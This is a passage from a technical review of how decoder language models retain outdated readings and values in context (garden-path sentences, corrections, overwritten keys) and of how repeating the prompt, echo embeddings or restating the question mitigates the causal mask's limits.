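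The missing comma or the choice of verb could have a similar effect. Ding therefore also tested sentences with a comma after the verb, and others with verbs such as "slept" that cannot take an object, and subtracted their effects. The study covered 24 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In the main test, which used 22 of them, the remaining effect averaged 0.72 nats (units of log-probability), which roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. This was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the man does hunt the deer. The effect was positive in all 22 models and clearly above zero in 21. The median effect was 0.36 nats on a second set of sentences and 1.05 nats on a third. When 12 of the models wrote their own continuations, the share with an object rose by 5 percentage points on average.

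A model could also have inferred that this writer tends to leave out commas. To check, Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which cannot be an object, and about two thirds of the effect disappeared. Another control, "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", contains the words "hunted the deer", but "the deer" can never be read as the object. This control produced a median of only 12% of the effect, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two Qwen models. In these three models, part of the trace apparently comes from the word sequence.

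Ding then patched nine models to find where the trace is stored, replacing the states at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is already the subject of a new clause. The next sentence could attend to these states at "the deer" and to the original states everywhere else. Across the nine models, 37% of the effect remained. Only about 1% remained in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the margin of error allows for about 20%. Qwen3-8B kept 71%, so models differ in how much they rely on these states. Most of the effect remained when the replacement states came from another context where "the deer" is also read as an object, which shows that the reduction came from changing the reading and not from the replacement itself.

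Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left the effect intact on average and nearly doubled it in the two largest models. This makes sense if those states carry the corrected reading and counteract the trace. The corrected reading also affected later text. The higher a model's surprisal at "ran", the lower its surprisal tended to be at the corresponding verb in another garden-path sentence. Some models also wrote such sentences themselves, in up to 29% of their continuations. Both readings therefore remain in the context, at different positions.

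### Corrected statements take another route

Ding also tested explicit corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The text continued with "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of the two days. In the control, the first sentence was about a dinner on Thursday, so Thursday appeared just as often. Across 200 texts, the outdated value gained between 0.6 and 2.3 nats relative to the control in eight of nine models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probabilities shifted away from the outdated value. A model that shifts toward the outdated value may still answer "Monday", but with less confidence than if the text had never put the meeting on Thursday.

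In six models, the pull toward "Thursday" persisted when Ding blocked the answer position's attention to the first sentence, but disappeared when Ding blocked attention to that sentence from all later positions. In Mistral-7B, for example, the pull grew by a third under the first block and fell to about zero under the second. The old value must therefore have reached the answer through the tokens in between, including the correction, rather than directly from the first sentence. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B relied more on the original statement, though about half the pull in the Llama model survived the block on the answer position.

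The causal mask explains why the state at "Thursday" stays fixed and cannot reflect the correction, but not why later states still carry the old value. The states at the end of the correction have both sentences in their prefix, so they could encode Monday alone. They may keep the old value because a correction makes sense only in relation to what it corrects, but Ding did not test this.

The result also means that hiding the original statement from the answer position would not be enough in most of these models. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that when they hid outdated records, the later states still contained information from them.

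Ding also replaced the states at the original statement with states computed after the label "Mistake:". These states could already reflect that the statement was wrong, yet most of the pull remained, contrary to Ding's prediction. The warning made little difference for "Thursday", whereas the reading in place when the model computed the states made a large difference for "the deer".

### Repair or reanalysis

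Researchers who study human reading disagree about whether people who reach a word like "ran" repair the structure they have already built or reanalyse the sentence from its words. A decoder can't change its earlier states, so Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, define repair as later positions relying on previously computed features that are specific to one reading. In reanalysis, later positions ignore those features and start from neutral ones, such as which words occurred.

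Sparse autoencoders are networks that break hidden states down into many components, called features, most of them inactive at any given time. In the small model Pythia-70M, features for both readings of the ambiguous sentence were active before later words showed which was right. The early state therefore did not represent only the wrong reading, and later tokens could have drawn on either.

Hanna and Mueller then asked Gemma-2-2B questions about complete sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled." The model was right 71% of the time for one kind of garden path and 83% for another. But the features behind its answers barely overlapped with those it had used to parse the sentences (0.2% and 0%), and changing the parsing features had little effect on the answers. The model didn't seem to build a new parse either, since many of the influential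 features simply promoted the answer "Yes". Neither repair nor human-like reanalysis describes this behavior well.

Ding found that later text depended heavily on the earlier reading, which seems to conflict with Hanna and Mueller's results. But Ding measured how one sentence affects the structure of the next, while Hanna and Mueller asked about a sentence's meaning. Ding also found that sentences with a stronger trace did not produce more wrong answers to questions about meaning. A model can evidently ignore an outdated state in one task and use it in another. The tiny overlap may also be partly an artefact of the method, since the feature sets were incomplete and a faithful account of Gemma's behaviour would need more than a thousand features.

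### Values overwritten many times

A long log can leave hundreds of outdated values in the context, whereas a garden-path sentence or a correction leaves one outdated reading. Psychologists call it proactive interference when old information disrupts the recall of newer information. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for it with streams such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock". In the main experiment, 46 keys like "visual art" each received between 3 and 400 values, in shuffled order. The model then had to report the latest value of every key.

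Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Mid-sized models began at 100%, and all but one had dropped to 0% by 400 updates. The largest models declined more slowly. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest update. With more updates, they came from earlier ones, and at the highest update counts models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

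More updates also make the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the text length fixed and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two keys but less than 5% of the time with all 46, so length alone cannot explain the failures. However, this test changed only how much the model had to report and kept the number of old values per key the same. The prompts without reassignments in *When Context Changes* are better evidence about the effect of old values, since models answered them correctly at the same length.

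Telling a model to forget the earlier values of a key raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a fake exchange: a question about the current values, an invented answer and a new request that introduced the remaining updates. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45. Although the old values were still in the context, the model could discount them when the text signalled a new task.

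Mentioning that a value is outdated can make a model more likely to answer with it. In *When Context Changes*, moving such a mention closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers with either placement.

### Recalling the first value and the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. Average accuracy was about 94% for both questions when each key had 3 values, but with 300 values it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Over the full range of value counts, all 39 models did worse on the latest value. In comparable experiments with people, by contrast, new information usually disrupts memory of the old more than the reverse.

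Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's results as the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored similarly on first values (178) and latest values (170), while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 on first values and 22 on latest values. A model would score 22 if it were always right with 3 values per key and always wrong with 10 or more. Such a sudden drop may have a cause other than interference, such as how the test handled the model's answers.

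Across all models, when a model failed to recall a key's latest value, it gave an earlier value of the same key 56% of the time and no value 42% of the time. Model size explained about half the variation in recall of first values but only 6% for latest values. Wang and Sun had tested a different set of models and found a clearer benefit of size for latest values. Both results are uncertain because many of the parameter counts for commercial models are estimates.

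### Mask, competition or training

Besides keeping the states of old values fixed, the causal mask could favour those values by giving earlier tokens more influence on the last position. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated this influence for a network with random weights. Information from an early token can reach the end through more intermediate tokens than information from a late one. In a simplified two-layer network, the influence of a token at a fraction *x* of the way through the text is proportional to ln(1/*x*), which is 4.6 at 1% of the way through, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0.1 at 90%.

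Real networks also have residual connections, which carry each position's own vector from layer to layer and give the last token a large advantage. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model closely matched the predicted pattern, and a trained one kept the pattern's broad shape. Early values may therefore have an advantage before training begins. Chowdhury doesn't claim that training cannot overcome this advantage, or that this measure of influence translates directly into accuracy.

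If this head start were the main cause, wrong answers should usually be early values. Chattaraj and Raj found this pattern when each key had only three values. But in *When Context Changes*, GPT-4o made seven errors after 64 overwrites, and each time it gave one of the two most recent outdated values. The near balance in Claude 4.5 Opus also suggests that models need not strongly prefer first values.

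Training matters. The small models in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) developed a preference for both ends of the text only when the training data favoured both ends. The precision of the trained weights also matters. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) stored the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in 4 bits instead of 16, and accuracy at 64 updates fell from 81.0% to 68.3%. The mask and the prompts were the same, so the mask alone does not determine how quickly accuracy falls.

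The most direct evidence concerns competition for attention between old and current values. In *When Context Changes*, when Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, a probe at the answer position still gave the current value an average probability above 80%, so the current value was available to the models. The study then raised the current value's attention scores at selected heads and lowered those of the old values, without changing any weights. It compared this with prompts that restated the current value just before the question.

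| Model | Original accuracy | Attention redirected | Current value restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |

The experiment shows that attention can control the answer, but it doesn't show that a model can find the current value unaided, because the software was given that information. A simpler version of the method, with a fixed adjustment, barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. Attention also may not explain the original errors equally well in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, old values received a much larger share of attention when the model was wrong than when it was right, but in Llama-3.1-8B the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

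The new value has to win this competition again as the conversation continues. In the study's tests on Pythia-160M, replacing the key at the update with one from a run in which the model had answered correctly fixed 93% of errors when the question came immediately after the update. It fixed only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

### Results on newer models

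Reasoning models now handle simple overwriting much better. In *When Context Changes*, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts that contained 256 old values of one variable, even when it reasoned briefly first. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. The study also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 on procurement and scheduling tasks whose constraints changed over time. Each model chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The other responses were missing, cut off or in the wrong format, so none of them clearly followed an outdated constraint.

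Longer logs with dependent updates were harder. Each of 40 logs listed 2,048 operations, many of which rotated parcels or software files among 16 slots. The model had to say what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18, although both were right on all 40 when the prompt stated the final contents.

Opus named an earlier occupant of the slot in 13 cases and ran out of space to answer in the other 9. The 13 wrong answers are weak evidence of interference, because after hundreds of rotations almost every item has been in almost every slot. In one of them, Opus traced the item backward correctly through 210 moves and then misread a single rotation. That looks more like an error in a long calculation than a failure to suppress an old value, and it is consistent with the trouble that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 had with long sequences of swaps.

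## What a second copy of the text makes available

A decoder can't revise the hidden state at the first "peach", but a prompt can supply another "peach" after the move. The simplest way is to give the three sentences of the peach example twice:

> The peach is in Box 1. The apple is in Box 2. Move the peach to Box 3. Box 3 contains the

The first copy takes up positions 1 to 21, the second copy positions 22 to 42, and the unfinished sentence positions 43 to 46. Adding the second copy does not change the hidden states in the first, because their prefixes stay the same. Each token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy and to the earlier part of its own copy.

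| Token | Position in first copy | Move in its prefix? | Position in second copy | Move in its prefix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "peach" in the first sentence | 2 | no | 23 | yes |
| "1" of Box 1 | 6 | no | 27 | yes |
| "peach" in the instruction | 17 | only "Move the peach" | 38 | yes |
| "3" of Box 3 | 20 | yes | 41 | yes |

The hidden state at position 23 can therefore represent that the peach has moved to Box 3. For example, attention could copy information about "peach" from position 17 to the "3" at position 20 in one layer, and the "peach" at position 23 could attend to position 20 in the next. Changing the text so that the apple moves instead can change the hidden state at position 23 but not the one at position 2.

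Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, describe the general pattern for *k* copies. They divide the attention weights into blocks, one for each pair of copies. When a copy attends to an earlier copy, the block is full. When it attends to itself, the causal mask applies as usual, and all blocks for later copies are zero. The share of the nonzero blocks that are full is

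$$\frac{k-1}{k+1},$$

which is one third for two copies and two thirds for five.

Two copies still give the model less than two-way attention would. Position 23 can attend to the "1" at position 6, but the model computed the state at position 6 without access to the move. Positions in a third copy could attend to the "1" at position 27, whose state can already take the move into account.

If the prompt repeats the question too, every token in the second copy can also attend to the question. This could help a lazy model, which could then start computing the contents of Box 3 during the second copy rather than at the query position. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, propose repetition for a similar reason. The order of context and question affects a decoder's answers, and repeating both lets each part of the prompt attend to the other.

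### A restatement or a new event

The sentence placing the peach in Box 1 appears again in the second copy, after the move. In an ordinary story, this would suggest that someone had put the peach back, but here the model has to treat the sentence as a restatement of where the peach was at the start.

In the peach example, both readings give the same answer because the second copy also repeats the move. The same is true whenever the copy restates the full starting situation before repeating the operations. But if a prompt repeats only the instruction to swap the contents of two boxes, a model that treats this as a second swap will undo the first. Likewise, if a prompt repeats only "Add two coins to the jar", the model could add four coins instead of two.

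Even when the final answer is the same, the two readings require different hidden states. At position 27, the peach is in Box 3 if the sentence is a restatement, and in Box 1 if it is a new event. Removals add another difficulty because the second copy mentions removed objects as present again. CodeLlama-13B often failed when an object returned after a removal, but Tang and colleagues did not test repeated texts, so it is unclear how much this problem affects them.

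A label between the copies can make it explicit that the second repeats the first. Leviathan and colleagues tried "Let me repeat that:", which worked about as well as plain repetition on most tasks. Few of those tasks involve updates, so the result is weak evidence about whether the label would help in a story where objects move.

### Repeating everything or only the current state

A full copy repeats the outdated values along with the current one. The simplified attention model in *When Context Changes* shows why this could matter. If the text states the current value *c* times and old values *k* times in total, and each current mention has a lead of Δ in its match score, the probability of copying the current value becomes

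$$P=\frac{c}{c+k\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

A full copy doubles both *c* and *k*, so the probability does not change. In the earlier case of 20 old values and a lead of 3, it stays at 50%. Adding one sentence that states only the current value raises it to 67%.

The calculation assumes that the second copy's mentions have the same match scores as the first copy's. The scores can differ, because the key at the second "Box 1" can reflect that this location is outdated. If the model uses that information, the lead grows and a full copy helps. Ding's test of the "Mistake:" label gives some reason to doubt that it does, since most of the pull toward the old value remained.

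Restating only the current state avoids the problem. The prompt could end with "Now the peach is in Box 3 and the apple is in Box 2", and the original text would remain available for questions about the past. Such restatements helped all five models in the attention experiment described earlier. But writing one requires knowing the current state. Software that keeps its own record of the boxes can supply it, but otherwise the model has to do the tracking that the restatement was supposed to make easier.

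*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) includes a prompt for answering questions about long conversations. The model first writes out, in order, every turn that set or changed the relevant entities, then the current value of each. It then applies four rules: later statements replace earlier ones, standing rules outrank past exceptions, the model must recalculate any figure whose inputs have changed, and a fact stays valid until something replaces it or it expires. The recalculation rule covers cases that a list of latest values would miss, such as a total calculated before one of the prices changed.

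Unlike a full copy, a summary can introduce a false statement, which then comes right before the question. Such errors may be hard to notice. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests of recall, more than 97% of incorrect retrievals came with no sign of uncertainty.

### A direct test with echo embeddings

The causal mask allows information from later in the first copy to reach early words of the second, but models may not put it there. When a text repeats, a model can predict each next token by copying it from the first copy. At the second "peach", for example, the model can predict "is" without working out where the peach is now.

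The most direct test comes from research on embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts so that software can compare their meanings. A common method averages the last-layer hidden states of all the tokens. In a decoder, this gives a lot of weight to states computed without access to the later words. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The states at "She loves summer" are identical in both, so the embeddings make the sentences seem closer in meaning than they are.

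Their solution, echo embeddings, gives the model a prompt such as "Rewrite the sentence:", followed by the sentence, then "rewritten sentence:" and the sentence again. The embedding is the average over the second occurrence only. The instruction is meant to encourage the model to use the first occurrence while processing the second. It also marks the second as a restatement, which should make the model less likely to treat it as a new event.

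To test whether later information reaches the early words, Springer and colleagues had GPT-4 write sets of three sentences with the same opening, *A*:

$$q=[A,B],\qquad s^{+}=[A,B^{+}],\qquad s^{-}=[A,B^{-}].$$

The sentences *q*, $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ all begin with *A* and differ only in their endings. *q* ends with *B*, $s^{+}$ with a paraphrase $B^{+}$, and $s^{-}$ with $B^{-}$, which has a different meaning. Each sentence was given to Mistral-7B twice in the same input, and only the states at *A* in the second occurrence were averaged. With a single copy, these averages would be identical for all three sentences. With two copies, the average for *q* was typically closer to the one for $s^{+}$ than to the one for $s^{-}$, so information about the endings must have reached the second occurrence of *A*.

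Part of this effect could come from copying. The last word of *A* comes just before the ending, so its hidden state may encode the ending's first word simply because the model is about to predict it. Averaging over *A* without its last word would have been a stricter test. The sentences also contain no updates, so the experiment doesn't show that the early words carry a correctly revised state.

In a second test, Springer and colleagues compared embeddings of whole sentences. When the misleading sentence began like the query and differed only later, ordinary embeddings did poorly and echo embeddings did well. Both methods did well when the openings differed, as expected if the advantage comes from access to later words. Real data from a standard set of sentence pairs showed a similar pattern. Echo embeddings reduced the error most for "The best thing you can do is to know your stuff" and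 "The best thing to do is to overcome the fussiness", which have similar openings and unrelated meanings.

Echo embeddings raised Mistral-7B's average score from 45.88 to 55.07, without further training, on a selection of tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including search, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Springer and colleagues used all 56 English datasets, and the average rose from 42.38 to 48.64. The average with echo embeddings was 49.02 when they halved the maximum text length so that two copies took no more computation than one.

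Fine-tuning the models for embeddings shrank the gain to 0.7 points, with the score rising from 63.98 to 64.68. These embeddings used the hidden state at the last token, which can attend to the whole text even without a second copy. Springer and colleagues suggest that a second copy still helps because this state depends on earlier tokens, whose states lack the later context. They did not test this explanation, but it would also apply to a query position. In the peach example, the final "the" can already attend to every sentence, but a second copy could give it more useful states to attend to.

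Kukić and colleagues tested the states of individual tokens more directly by training seven decoder models to label each word, for example as part of a person's name. In all seven, repeating the text gave a higher average score than either of two ways of removing the causal mask. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from 3.1 points in Qwen3-1.7B to 0.1 in Gemma2-9B. The comparison somewhat favours repetition because it uses the number of copies that worked best for each model.

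### Restating the text in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning also creates new mentions after the update. If it writes "The peach was in Box 1, but it is now in Box 3", the new "peach" has the complete move in its prefix, and the sentence states the revised location outright. Later tokens can attend to that sentence for the location instead of combining the original sentences again.

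Written reasoning also gives the model another forward pass with each new token, whereas a prompt containing a second copy is still processed in a single pass. For a long chain of dependent swaps, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap and use it to work out the next.

Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out steps also helps with tracking because it would shorten the stretches over which the model has to maintain whether an object is present or removed. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the box number became steadily less accurate at recognizing this as the number of operations grew. Tang and colleagues did not test the explanation, and the removal mark that the model used, which was at the object, stayed relatively stable.

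Many reasoning models begin by restating the question without being told to. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect these openings. They found them in 71% to 86% of three open models' responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the openings averaged about 219 tokens. The openings probably contain more than the question, since adding a restatement to each solution in a later experiment added only 39 tokens on average.

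Responses with such an opening were correct 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% for those without, but the problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. Hao and colleagues also found that, in the last layer, attention from response tokens to the opening averaged 13.7% in correct responses and 10.4% in wrong ones. Attention to the original question hardly differed (5.8% and 5.5%). This fits the idea that the model works from its own restatement, but response length could also contribute, because the averages include the opening's attention to itself, which counts for more in short responses.

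In a more informative experiment, Hao and colleagues took wrong answers without a restatement, cut each in half, and let the model continue either directly or after the words "now I need to look back at the question again:".

| Model | Correct when continued directly | Correct after the inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.6% | 10.6% |

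The base model, which has no reasoning training, did not benefit. The experiment had no neutral phrase for comparison, so the inserted words may have helped the other two models partly by prompting them to reconsider. In a separate test on harder problems, inserting a similar reminder and the full question worked better than generic words such as "Hmm", which suggests that the content of the question matters too.

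### The cost of repetition

Repetition increases attention computation the most. With *n* tokens, the causal mask permits *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs of positions, or 325 for the 25-token peach example. Repeating all 25 tokens gives 1,275 pairs, almost four times as many. The rest of the computation only doubles. If attention between tokens makes up a share *s* of the original computation, repeating the whole prompt multiplies the total by

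$$2(1-s)+4s=2+2s.$$

For short prompts, this is close to 2. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead for Qwen2.5-3B on prompts averaging 236 tokens and also tried alternatives with lower overhead.

| Input | Tokens in cache | Arithmetic operations before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt once | 236 | 1.55 trillion |
| Prompt twice | 471 | 3.14 trillion |
| Prompt twice, first copy then deleted from the cache | 236 | 3.15 trillion |
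| Prompt and a summary by the model | 277 | 3.68 trillion |
| Prompt and selected tokens | 280 | 2.48 trillion |

Repeating a prompt doubles its key-value cache, whatever its length. At Kwon and colleagues' figure of 800 kilobytes per token, one copy of a 10,000-token prompt takes 8 gigabytes and two copies take 16. Each answer token also has twice as many prompt positions to attend to. Leviathan and colleagues suggested keeping only the second copy in the cache, which would avoid the extra memory and the extra attention. When Widjaja and colleagues tried this, average accuracy on seven tests fell to 64.4%, below the 66.9% for a single copy, so the model was evidently still using the first copy when it answered.

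A summary takes less memory than a full copy but more computation, because the model has to write it first. Writing it is also slower, since the model produces one token at a time but can process a copied prompt in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt did not increase response time, except in Claude models on very long requests. If the first copy is already in the cache, its entries stay valid, and the model only has to process the second copy.

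The method in the last row, PartRep, repeats only the 15% of tokens that a small added network expects to be hardest to predict from the preceding text. It kept most of the benefit of a full copy on general tests, but a list of isolated tokens is poorly suited to updates. In the peach example, PartRep might add "peach", "1" and "3" without showing which box is current. Widjaja and colleagues recognise that isolated tokens can lose the relations between words, and offer an option that also repeats the neighbouring words.

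## Measured gains from repeating the prompt

Since 2023, several research groups have measured how much it helps to repeat part or all of a prompt. The first studies repeated questions, and later ones repeated sets of documents and then whole prompts.

### Re-reading the question

In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) gave models a problem, then the words "Read the question again:" and the problem a second time. They ran 112 experiments on 14 sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, mostly with text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023.

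Repeating the question in the prompt raised text-davinci-003's average accuracy by 3.8 points on arithmetic, 2.5 on commonsense and 1.9 on symbolic problems when the model answered directly. GPT-3.5 improved in 71% of the experiments that used it. Llama-2-70B, an open model without instruction training, gained 9 points on one arithmetic set and lost 4.8 on another when it reasoned step by step. Accuracy peaked when the question appeared two or three times and then fell, possibly because many copies led the models to write out the question again.

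The words between the copies may matter a little, though the differences are small enough that they could be chance. On the GSM8K maths problems, GPT-3.5 was right 78.8% of the time with one copy, 79.4% with a plain second copy and 80.6% when "Read the question again:" introduced the second copy.

### Documents in the wrong order

Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, studied questions whose answers require two to four documents, the kind on which Huang and colleagues tested the prefix mask. They removed the irrelevant documents and tried every order of the rest, using 200 questions for each number of required documents. They scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. In all four models, the best and worst orders differed by at least 10 points, and the gap reached 26 points as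 the number of documents grew.

Part of this gap arises because Yu and colleagues picked the best and worst orders for each question, judged by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This selection exaggerates the gap more with four documents, which have 24 possible orders, than with a pair, which has two. An arbitrary order therefore loses less than 26 points.

Their remedy was to repeat the whole set of documents. They proved that *k* copies of a text with *k* relevant documents contain those documents in every possible order. Suppose the text gives documents C, B and A, but the reasoning runs from A to B to C. Three copies contain that sequence:

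$$\underbrace{C\;B\;\mathbf{A}}_{\text{copy 1}}\quad\underbrace{C\;\mathbf{B}\;A}_{\text{copy 2}}\quad\underbrace{\mathbf{C}\;B\;A}_{\text{copy 3}}$$

The proof takes the first document of the desired order from the first copy, the second from the second copy, and so on, which always works because every copy contains every document. Fewer copies are often enough, because the sequence needs a new copy only when the next document comes earlier in each copy than the last one used. Two copies cover five of the six orders of three documents and 12 of the 24 orders of four.

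The theorem shows that the repeated prompt contains the useful sequence, treating the other documents in the copies as noise, but it does not show that a model follows that sequence. Repeating the text can also do harm when it describes updates. If a text says "Move the peach to Box 3. Move the peach to Box 5.", two copies also contain the move to Box 5 followed by the move to Box 3. An extra order is harmless when all the facts hold at once, but this one puts the peach in Box 3 instead of Box 5.

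The largest gain came from Llama-3.1-8B on questions that need four documents and a comparison, such as which of two films had the older director. A second copy of the prompt raised its score from 34.9 to 65.1. The table shows the effect on another dataset, HotpotQA. Its bridge questions require linking one document to the next, while its comparison questions involve two things that the model can look up separately.

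| Model | Change on bridge questions | Change on comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.6 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.7 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +8.7 | +5.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +5.5 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.0 | −2.2 |

Order can't be the whole explanation, although this is the pattern to expect if repetition helps by fixing the order. A third copy turned most of the losses on comparison questions into gains, including a 15-point gain in Phi-3.5-mini, and on a second dataset comparison questions improved with just two copies.

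Changing the order within the second copy gives more direct evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, shuffling or reversing the documents in the second copy worked better than a plain copy on three of four question types. Yu and colleagues also found that repetition helped most when the original order was the worst. This second finding is weaker evidence because scores picked for being unusually low tend to rise under any change of prompt.

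### Repeating the whole prompt

Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models in February and March 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each model on seven benchmarks, comparing one copy of the prompt with two copies, and asked it not to reason before answering. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the options first, which made ten tests per model and 70 in all.

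Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, only about seven tests would reach it, split about evenly between gains and losses.

The largest gain came on a task that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the benefit of repetition. The model reads a list of 50 names and must give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. In their other custom task, the model must find the name that comes between two given names in a list of 40. All seven models improved greatly on both tasks, so they may account for 14 of the 47 wins. Three copies often did much better than two.

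A lazy model, one that doesn't number the names as it first reads them, would produce this result on the name list. With a single copy of the prompt, it would have to count to 25 at the query position. In the second copy, every name comes after the question, so the model can count as it reads. No one appears to have checked whether this happens inside the models.

Later tests by other groups found smaller gains. When Widjaja and colleagues repeated the full prompt for Qwen2.5-3B, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 68.5%. Accuracy rose 3.1 points on GSM8K but fell 2.2 on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Gemma 4-E4B also lost 1.1 points on MMLU, while Llama 3.2-3B gained 0.7. On a long-text benchmark, repetition helped Qwen2.5-3B by 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but made no difference at 16,000.

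Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, found that repeating the prompt raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score on five text benchmarks by 3.1 points when the model answered directly. They also tested newer commercial models, but on questions about images, repeating both the image and the question. Average scores over 12 benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A search of recent preprints found no text-only replication on the strongest models of late 2026.

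### Evidence that the causal mask is responsible

A repeated prompt is longer, so the model does more computation before it answers. To check whether length alone helps, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops to the length of two copies, and accuracy did not improve. The gains from repetition were also larger when the options came before the question. In that order, a model given one copy processes every option before it reaches the question. With a second copy, it processes the options again with the question already in context.

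Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, studied a related effect, the order of the prompt's parts, in 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four reading tests in which each item had a passage, a question and four options. With the passage first, the models were right 69.3% of the time. With the passage last, accuracy fell to 54.5%, about the same as with no passage.

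Unfamiliarity with the second order does not seem to be the main cause. The gap was about as large in models without instruction training, and five worked examples in that order recovered only 3.1 points. The models could still recite 94.7% of the options, so they had not lost that information either. In Flan-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, the gap was only 2.3 points.

Ok and Lee then intervened on the options directly:

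| Order and intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, with the options' hidden states patched in from the passage-first prompt | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8% |
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 42.5% |

The patching result is the best evidence that the causal mask contributes to the gap. Patching closed 40% of the gap, compared with 56% for repeating the options, even though it adds no tokens and moves no text closer to the answer. The gap therefore depends partly on what the options' hidden states contain.

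The drop to 42.5% is harder to interpret. In the first row of the table, the options also lack access to the passage, yet accuracy was 12 points higher. Part of the drop probably comes from imposing an attention pattern that the models were not trained with.

### Why repeating only the question may do nothing

In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, 500 questions from each of three reading datasets, with each question appearing one, three or five times. The number of repetitions made no significant difference (p = 0.70), although some small models gained up to 6 points when they had to answer without a passage.

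In their main setup, the passage came first and all copies of the question followed it. Even the first copy could attend to the whole passage, and the passage could not attend to any copy, so the causal mask gives little reason to expect a gain from repetition. Xu and colleagues also repeated only the question, but a maths question contains all the facts the model needs, so those facts were repeated too.

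A second setup challenges the simple explanation more. Shaier and colleagues also put the question both before and after the passage, which lets the model use the question while processing the passage. Accuracy was no better than with the ordinary passage-first prompt. On HotpotQA, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 58% with the ordinary prompt and 56% with the question on both sides.

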